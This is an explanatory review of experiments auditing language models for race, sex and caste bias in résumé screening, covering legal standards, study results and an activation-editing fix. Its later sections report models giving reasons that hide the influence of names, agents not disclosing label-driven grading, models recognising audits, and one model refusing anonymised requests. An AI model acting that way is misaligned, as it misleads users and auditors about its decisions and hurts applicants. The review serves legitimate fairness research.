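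Paired experiments assume that a researcher can change an applicant's race without changing anything else. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this assumption reflects a misunderstanding of race. Her main examples are about policing, but she extends the argument to employment.

In Kohler-Hausmann's view, slavery, segregation and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning, so race can't be reduced to skin colour or a first name. A person's race also affects what other facts about them mean. A résumé that lists a scholarship, a summer job at a country club and a degree from an expensive university may suggest a comfortable upbringing under one name and a rise from a disadvantaged background under another. If so, the two applicants differ in more than race, even though every other word is the same.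 Kohler-Hausmann concludes that identifying discrimination takes more than measuring a causal effect, because it also requires an account of what the racial categories are and what fair treatment demands, given the history of those categories.

Courts have often used the definition she rejects. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a well-known passage from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

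*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two replies that keep the causal approach. The first is that the experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race, which is an ordinary thing to change. The second treats race as a bundle of components, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and studies the effect of each. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, dispute the first reply. They argue that perceiving someone's race is bound up with how one perceives the rest of the person, so the experimenter can't change one and hold the other fixed.

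Researchers can change the name on a résumé and nothing else, so they can establish whether the name changes a language model's output. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against calling that change the effect of race. Gaebler and colleagues removed the names of colleges because a historically Black college would reveal race. That was sensible for their purpose, but their experiment therefore can't detect a model that rates graduates of such colleges lower. Researchers can't determine from the data whether attending one is part of a person's race or a separate qualification.

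### The legal question and the meaning of a zero gap

A paired-résumé experiment bears on disparate treatment, which Kline and colleagues say occurs when an applicant's perceived race or sex influences an employer's decision, whether the reason is dislike or beliefs about productivity. They are less sure that statistics from such an experiment could win a case alone. When a model makes the decision, the plaintiff still has to prove the employer's motive.

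The plaintiff must also have a right to sue, and a fictitious applicant has lost no job. Neumark says that American courts allow organisations that run such tests to bring claims, while Kline and colleagues consider the question unresolved. A real applicant whom the model rejected could use the experiment as supporting evidence.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the experiment may simply have been too small to detect a difference. If a researcher tests 100 pairs and finds two discordant pairs in each direction, the gap is zero, but the 95 per cent interval extends about 4 points either way, which is wide enough to include the gaps in both human experiments. A zero may also be an average of opposite gaps, as with gender in the study by Kline and colleagues. For example, a model could favour women for nursing jobs and men for warehouse jobs by the same amount.

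Even a precisely estimated gap of zero for every job does not rule out disparate impact, because the experiment holds constant everything that might cause it. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed, since two applicants with the same schooling would have received the same answer whatever their names, yet it excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate. A language model that favours certain employers, postcodes or hobbies can likewise treat every matched pair identically and still reject one group far more often.

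Gaebler and colleagues imagine a model that deletes the name and pronouns before it reads an application. An experiment that changed only those details would always find a gap of zero. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their real applications, the adverse impact ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what was left, including their past jobs and the way they spoke in interviews.

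## What paired-résumé experiments on language models have found

Published experiments differ on which applicants language models favour. Some early ones found that models preferred White names, as human employers do. Most later ones found a preference for women, and several also found one for Black applicants. Experiments on the newest models have mostly found no reliable response to names. The gaps are usually a few percentage points at most, so the results differ more in direction than in size.

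### Early tests

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) was one of the first large tests. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, and varied the age, sex and race of the person concerned. Claude 2 was more likely to decide in favour of women and people who were not White, and less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. The effect was stronger when the prompt stated the person's race and sex than when it gave only a name.

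*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reported a much-quoted result that pointed the other way. It tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers rather than answering questions. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so screening software can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Using 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 names, the study found that the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1 per cent of cases and women's names in 11.1 per cent.

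A "case" here is a significance test, so the 85.1 per cent is the share of tests that favoured White names and does not measure how many places Black applicants lost. The result also depended on how common the names were. In one set, the White names were more common than the Black names, in proportion to the population, and in another the two were equally common. Wilson and Caliskan report that matching the names differently could change which race the models favoured in most cases. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was.

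The early evidence on chat models was weaker. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind free ChatGPT, to score one résumé for each of ten occupations from 1 to 100 under 32 names. They ran every combination 50 times with each of three prompts, producing 48,000 scores. When the prompt asked for a general rating, résumés with White names scored 1.14 points higher than those with Asian names, 0.91 higher than those with Black names and 0.75 higher than those with Hispanic names. When the prompt asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the applicant, race made no significant difference. The repeated runs added no new résumés, so these results rest on ten résumés and four names for each combination of race and sex.

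Armstrong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write a résumé for each name, and the stereotypes were clearer in these résumés. The women's résumés had about 16 months less experience than the men's. Some résumés for Asian and Hispanic names, but none for White or Black names, listed education or jobs abroad.

### Higher scores for women, but lower salary estimates

An and colleagues ran a far larger audit, which they summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictional résumés, assigned experience, education and skills at random, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher, and Black men 0.30 lower.

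These differences nearly cancel out in a comparison by race alone. Black women outscored White women by 0.16 points and Black men trailed White men by 0.30, so with equal numbers of men and women, the average gap between Black and White applicants was 0.07 points. An auditor who compared races and sexes separately would have missed the group that the model scored lowest.

Small differences in score matter most near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants, GPT-3.5's scoring would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points relative to White men's and lower Black men's by 1.4. If 35 per cent of White men advanced, the lowest adverse impact ratio would be between Black men and Black women, at 33.6/36.7, or 0.92. This is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but VoxDev's article estimates that a bias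 of this size could affect about 150,000 Black men in the American labour force.

Rozado made each model choose between two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and repeated the test. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, report that Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and that nearly all preferred women. The preference became negligible when Rozado had the models score one CV at a time, which is consistent with their using sex mainly to break ties. Most of the models also tended to choose the candidate listed first.

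Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women extended to Japan, where women hold about 11 per cent of managerial jobs. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, put each under 12 men's and 12 women's names, and asked five models in Japanese to score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. Résumés with women's names also scored 0.14 points higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit".

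Telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and sex did not significantly reduce the gap. Removing the name did, because nothing else distinguished the two applications. The models still gave the identical prompts different scores about 17 per cent of the time, even at temperature 0. GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Language models can favour women in hiring and still offer them lower pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked in separate prompts whether to hire an applicant and what salary to offer. Across all the models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely than men with the same résumé to be recommended for hiring, yet most of the models offered women less. The largest pay gap was 11 cents on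 the dollar, for one model in one industry, but across all industries it was under 3 cents.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found lower salary estimates for women in a larger experiment. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five mostly older models estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men, a gap that a study of callbacks alone would miss. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. When both versions had the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

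### Fourteen models and the claim of a reversal

Gao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models from different years. They tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants, and all but one of them on 48,048 pairs of men and women. Positive gaps in the table favour White applicants or men, and negative gaps favour Black applicants or women. An asterisk marks a gap that stays significant after correction for the number of models.

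| Model | Accepted in race test | White minus Black (points) | Pairs where only White accepted / only Black accepted | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | 953 / 443 | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | 381 / 527 | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01* | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | 404 / 571 | −0.41* |
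| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 / 467 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04* | 543 / 792 | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67* | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
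| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | 511 / 895 | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that favoured White applicants and men. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models. They suggest that the cause is post-training, in which the developer tunes a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

The individual gaps are well measured, and chance can't plausibly explain a split of 953 to 443. The claim about generations is much weaker because only one model represents 2023. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured women and minorities in Anthropic's test, though on different decisions. Even the evidence on GPT-3.5 is mixed. The model favoured men in Gao and colleagues' experiment and women in the one VoxDev describes, while Armstrong and colleagues found only a borderline preference for men on one of three prompts. OpenAI released several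 versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the prompts and résumés also differed.

The later models show no steady trend either, and they only partly fit Gao and colleagues' suggestion that models first favoured Black applicants and then moved towards neutrality as post-training improved. OpenAI's three small models fit it, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table (April 2026), has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest, while the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, has almost none. Size as well as release date could explain that difference. All the models answered without reasoning first, from a prompt that did not describe the work, so the results may not carry over to an employer that uses the same models differently.

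The paper does not explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 per cent of applicants in the race test but 45 per cent in the gender test. It also dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, though this does not affect the contrast with 2023.

GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but changing the name still changed its decision in 7.4 per cent of the race pairs, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The study did not include a control that swapped one White name for another, so these changes may not be due to race.

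### The same gaps under the four-fifths rule

If the 91 per cent acceptance rate is the average for the two groups, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92.1 per cent of White applicants and 89.9 per cent of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.98, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A gap of 2.12 points would violate the rule only if the favoured group's acceptance rate were below about 10.6 per cent. The relative gap is larger for rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10.1 per cent of Black applicants and 7.9 per cent of White applicants, so Black applicants were about 27 per cent more likely to be rejected.

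Only one result in the table falls below 0.80. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 22 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.79. The four-fifths rule thus flags Claude 3 Haiku for disadvantaging men but passes the one model that favoured White applicants. The flag is reasonable because the gap is the largest in the study, but it also depends on Claude 3 Haiku's acceptance rate, which was far lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's. If Claude 3 Haiku had accepted 91 per cent of applicants with the same 5.8-point gap, the ratio would have been 0.94.

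### Whether post-training is the cause

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an analysis of six models, found that every gender bias it detected favoured women, but added that attributing this to post-training would require comparing a model before and after that stage. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison with ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*.

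Wang and colleagues invented 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations and wrote eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block of text near the top explicitly stated these characteristics. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in both qualifications and demographics, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic affected the model's choices.

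In the post-trained models, being a woman raised the odds of selection by 13 per cent and being Black raised them by 8 per cent, while having a disability lowered them by 6 per cent. A woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent and the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent.

These percentages are so large partly because the models hardly responded to anything before post-training, including candidates' qualifications. Post-training also increased the weight on each qualification by between 235 and 352 per cent, so the weight on sex and race grew by only about 10 to 50 per cent relative to qualifications. Much of the effect may come from turning a model that chooses almost at random into one that uses whatever the résumé contains.

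The result supports post-training as a cause, but it does not fit the part of Gao and colleagues' explanation in which models first copy a preference for White applicants from their training text. The models that Wang and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates even before post-training. This is weak evidence against that part of the explanation, because those models responded to so little and nobody has run the same comparison on GPT-3.5.

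Post-training can also make models choose women more often overall without removing occupational stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined stories in which models had to choose a worker's sex. Each stage of post-training made them more likely to choose a woman, and after the last stage the odds of choosing a woman were about three times those of the original model. But the models still associated the same occupations with men or women as before.

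### Models released in 2026

Audits of more recent models have mostly found no overall preference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. It paired 12 invented profiles for each task with 40 names and asked the models for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models accepted 56 per cent of applicants, and the acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black names were rated 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction.

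This null result is more convincing than most because Vohra and Ravikiran worked out how large an effect they could have missed. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. They could not set such a tight limit for lending or triage. The hiring results still come from 12 profiles, which may not resemble the applications any employer receives.

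The models could often identify the experiment as a test when asked. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under names of different races, the models always ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what such requests were for, they described a test of bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. They also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that the models were making a special effort to appear fair about race. Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. The models mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time, and race still had no detectable effect on the rankings.

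Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two still newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 real CVs for 11 jobs. Neither a name nor a stated sex, ethnicity or region of origin had a significant effect on scores or ranks. But both models' shortlists varied over seven runs on unchanged CVs. An average of 30 per cent of the top five candidates dropped off GPT-6 Luna's shortlist in any one run, and 18 per cent dropped off GPT-6.1 Sol's.

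Variation between runs can hide a bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a small model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and found statistically significant differences of up to 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's estimated differences were about as large, but its scores varied roughly eight times as much between runs, so the differences were indistinguishable from noise. For an applicant near the cut-off, rerunning GPT-6 Luna mattered about as much as changing the name.

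Surnames in India can signal caste, so paired résumés can also test for caste bias. Roy and colleagues gave four open-weight models, which anyone can download, résumés under surnames associated with the protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes and under other surnames. They found no significant overall difference, but some individual scores diverged sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored a résumé for a technology job 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications, it scored the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. They picked such examples afterwards from thousands of scores, and other examples went the opposite way, so these gaps suggest unstable scoring more than caste bias.

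Small models can still show bias against women and candidates who are not White. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models small enough to run on a home computer. They stated each candidate's sex or race and varied the wording of the job posting. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while cooperative language partly reversed this effect. Postings that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style lowered the scores of candidates who were not White.

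### What the laboratories test themselves

Developers report much less about hiring than these outside researchers do. The system cards that developers publish with new models have commonly relied on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5, both from 2025, include it. A typical BBQ question describes a grandfather and his grandson and asks which of them struggled with a phone. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the correct answer is that one can't tell.

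*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran BBQ and nine other tests on ten leading models. Nearly all the models gave the neutral answer on BBQ, so it no longer distinguished between them. A hiring test on the same models found an average gender bias of 0.39, while Discrim-Eval, the set of decisions Anthropic published with its 2023 study, found 0.04. The tests measure different things, so these scores are not directly comparable, but a good result on BBQ is little evidence of how a model will treat job applicants, and an employer has to test the model on hiring to find out.

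### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of model. An embedding model measures the similarity of two texts, and every word in a résumé, including the name, affects the result. When Wilson and Caliskan shortened the résumés, so that the name made up a larger share of the text, the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2 per cent. A chat model can give the name no weight, and its developer has usually tuned it to avoid open prejudice. The 85.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT or Claude would do with an application.

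The form of the question matters too, but perhaps less than researchers have supposed. In an experiment on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this would also happen in hiring and found that it did not. Their study allowed ties, however, and some of the effect may appear only when a model has to choose, as in Rozado's tests.

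Measuring a different outcome can reverse the apparent direction of bias, even within one study. Gerszberg and colleagues found a bias towards women when they asked models about hiring, but a bias towards men when they asked most of the same models about pay.

Researchers also signal group membership in different ways. The strongest evidence of a preference for women and Black candidates, from Wang and colleagues, comes from résumés that state sex and race. The recent tests that found no preference relied mainly on names, which are a weaker signal. Stating demographics makes a model's response easier to measure, but few applicants state their race on a résumé, so tests that use names are closer to ordinary screening.

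Occupation has had a less consistent effect. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women grew with an occupation's wages, but Hoffstedde and colleagues found similar gaps for finance managers, doctors and nurses. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men only for jobs that mostly women do, and only when the prompt asked about hiring. Because so many of these choices change the result, a finding that "language models favour women" or "language models favour White applicants" needs to specify the model, prompt and task.

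### Gaps that favour women and minorities

Many researchers think these gaps arose because developers overcorrected when training their models to avoid prejudice against women and minorities. The comparison of models before and after post-training supports this interpretation. So does the result from Japan, where women scored higher even on fit with a workplace culture that men have long dominated, a difference that is hard to justify by any fact about the candidates.

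Another possibility is that the models respond to what a qualification implies in context. An employer might infer that a Black woman has more ability than a White man in the same position because she probably overcame more to get there. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but penalised them more when the résumé listed no work experience. A uniform bonus for belonging to a group would not produce both effects. The researchers could not say whether the models' apparent assumptions about the groups were accurate.

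The results for disabled candidates make it harder to apply either explanation generally. The models selected these candidates less often, even though they also overcome obstacles and developers presumably don't want models to be prejudiced against them. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only models in their sample with fully open data. Safety examples arguing for equal treatment of disabled people were 34 per cent less common than those about sex and 40 per cent less common than those about race. Post-training may teach models to favour the groups discussed most in the data, though a correlation across three groups in one family of models can't establish that.

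Under American law, an employer has little reason to care which explanation is right. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. The lower courts had rejected her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down that extra requirement, holding that Title VII protects individuals and sets the same standard of proof for everyone.

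A man rejected by Claude 3 Haiku would therefore face no higher burden than a Black applicant rejected by GPT-3.5-turbo, and would have the same difficulty proving the employer's motive. An employer that knowingly kept a model because it favoured women could not easily defend the preference as affirmative action, because a preference that came with the vendor's model, and may change with the next version, is not an affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary preferences in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), but only under a plan that the employer had adopted to correct a marked imbalance in its own workforce.

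## Whether the results hold in realistic use

Most published experiments on language models give the model little more than a résumé, a job and a question. An employer's prompt may also describe the company and its culture, and include a limit on the number of interviews. If such details change how a model responds to an applicant's name, the model can pass a simple test and still favour one group when an employer uses it.

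### Adding the details of a real job

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked eight models whether to interview the candidate. Four of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were open-weight.

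Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The first reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The second, taken from Anthropic's 2023 study, warned against discriminating for or against disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth explained the principles of equal treatment at length. With a simple prompt, the average racial gap was below 2 percentage points for every model.

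Karvonen and Marks then told the models that the job was at Meta, named three locations and pasted in a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that the models favoured Black candidates or women.

| Model | Black minus White, simple prompt | Black minus White, Meta prompt | Women minus men, Meta prompt |
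|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The largest average gap was nearly 12 points, and gaps under single instructions reached 15. Company descriptions from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted passages about welcoming people from varied backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page. Those passages might otherwise have explained why the models favoured Black candidates and women.

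The Meta prompt also made the models stricter, which can by itself change the percentage-point gap between racial groups. Mistral Small accepted 87 per cent of candidates with the simple prompt and 40 per cent with the Meta prompt. If its underlying scores followed bell curves, the stricter standard alone would have widened a 2-point gap to about 4 points. This doesn't explain most of the 11.6-point gap, so the added text probably changed how much the model responded to race.

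None of the four instructions worked best for every model. With the legal reminder, the racial gap was 1.3 points for GPT-4o but 11.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. With the warning against both kinds of discrimination, Mistral Small's gap was 4.1 points, compared with 13 or more under the other instructions, but Gemini's was 10.8. An employer that finds a good wording for one model therefore has to test it again on the next. Every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment didn't measure how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions did not remove the gaps, however, and neither did a similar instruction in the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues.

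Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the gaps. Karvonen and Marks say that this eliminated measurable racial bias in the Meta setting, but in their detailed results GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 points under all four instructions.

Larger gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. The average racial gap was between 5 and 8 percentage points for all three commercial models tested. With this prompt and the hidden-assumptions instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of White ones, an adverse impact ratio of 0.50. With the simple prompt and the same instruction, its ratio was 0.97, so an auditor who used only the simple prompt would have reported that GPT-4o easily passed the four-fifths rule.

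Models told to select the "top 10 per cent" also accepted very different shares of candidates, so stating a selection rate in a prompt evidently doesn't set the actual rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted between 58 and 68 per cent, depending on the anti-bias instruction, while GPT-4o accepted between 9 and 28 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone, so Karvonen and Marks left it out of that comparison.

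These results come from one occupation, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. The models date from 2025 or earlier. When Ul Haq and colleagues tested newer models on CVs for 11 jobs, they still found a small bias linked to names. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a simple test can miss a bias than it is evidence that today's models favour Black candidates or women by 10 points.

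### Editing what the model represents

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. As a language model reads, each of its layers converts every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, moving an activation along the direction for sex makes the model treat the person more as a man or more as a woman, depending on which way it moves.

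Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised the direction for race in four steps, and did the same for sex:

1. They ran the model on Anthropic's hypothetical decisions, in versions about White people and versions about Black people, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely would not dominate. They scaled the result to length 1, which gave the direction $u$.
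3. They measured how far along $u$ each group's average lay and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model read a job application, they moved every activation $v$ along $u$ until it sat at the midpoint.

For a single direction, the edited activation is

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. Suppose the White average lies at 3 and the Black average at 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves an activation at 2.8 and an activation at 0.9 both to 2, and leaves the rest of what they encode unchanged. Setting the position to zero instead would be simpler, but in early trials this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

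The next table shows the effect on the four open-weight models with the Meta prompt. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the edit had harmed the model.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 40% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 54% | 67% | −3.7 |
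| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 80% | 79% | −0.5 |

The edit also worked when the résumé had no name on it. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Black colleges' alumni by an average of 7.6 points, a gap that deleting names from applications would not have reduced. After the edit, both models favoured the mostly White colleges' alumni, by about 1 and 2 points.

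The averages understate the gaps that remained after the edit, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Under one anti-bias instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 percentage points more often than men, and under another it accepted men 3.2 points more often. The edit also raised acceptance rates for both White and Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 per cent of White and 59 per cent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 per cent of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks did not check whether the additional candidates were good ones, and a general-knowledge test can't show that.

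An employer can use this method only on a model whose internal workings it can access. This includes open-weight models but not GPT or Claude models used through an API.

### Reasons that leave out race and sex

A recruiter who reads a model's reasoning may not be able to tell that its decision was biased. In settings where the decisions showed a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no explanation that mentioned race or sex.

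They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode switched on, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the race or sex changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never acknowledged either. For one résumé, which described a long career in military IT, the model reached opposite decisions with explanations that would each look reasonable to someone who saw only one. It accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams, on the grounds that her skills were transferable, but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, on the grounds that the old-fashioned format and lack of experience at modern technology companies put him outside the top tier.

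*Biases in the Blind Spot* extended this work with a method that also looks for influences nobody has thought of. A language model reads a few applications and proposes features that might matter, such as sex, writing style or knowledge of a language. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. McNemar's test shows whether the feature shifts the tested model's decisions. If the tested model cites the feature as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions, the method discards the feature as disclosed.

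On the same collection of résumés, this method found undisclosed preferences for women and for Black candidates, each in five of seven models. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because the models reasoned before answering. The method also found a preference that a conventional audit of race and sex would have missed. QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4 points more often if they knew Spanish, which the job did not require.

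To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features in loan decisions, and the method detected 85 per cent of these planted biases. It can still miss a feature that the first model never proposes. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed features for that reason.

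Disclosing a preference doesn't remove it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few undisclosed biases partly because its responses mentioned demographics so often. One race-related feature came up in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background as adding "diversity value", which a human reader could at least notice and object to.

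Newer models also leave influences out of their stated reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to grade written answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers attributed to a more capable model, and the agents mostly did not tell the user that the labels had affected the scores. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Grading labelled answers is much like scoring job applications with names attached, though the study did not test hiring.

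### Whether models recognise the test

A model might also behave better in an audit because it can tell that it is being audited. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked 12 models to identify the tests. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.50. The newest model scored highest within each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models also differ between test prompts and real ones.

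A model's recognising a test matters to an audit only if it changes the model's answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the part of a model's activations linked to recognising a test changed its safety-related behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

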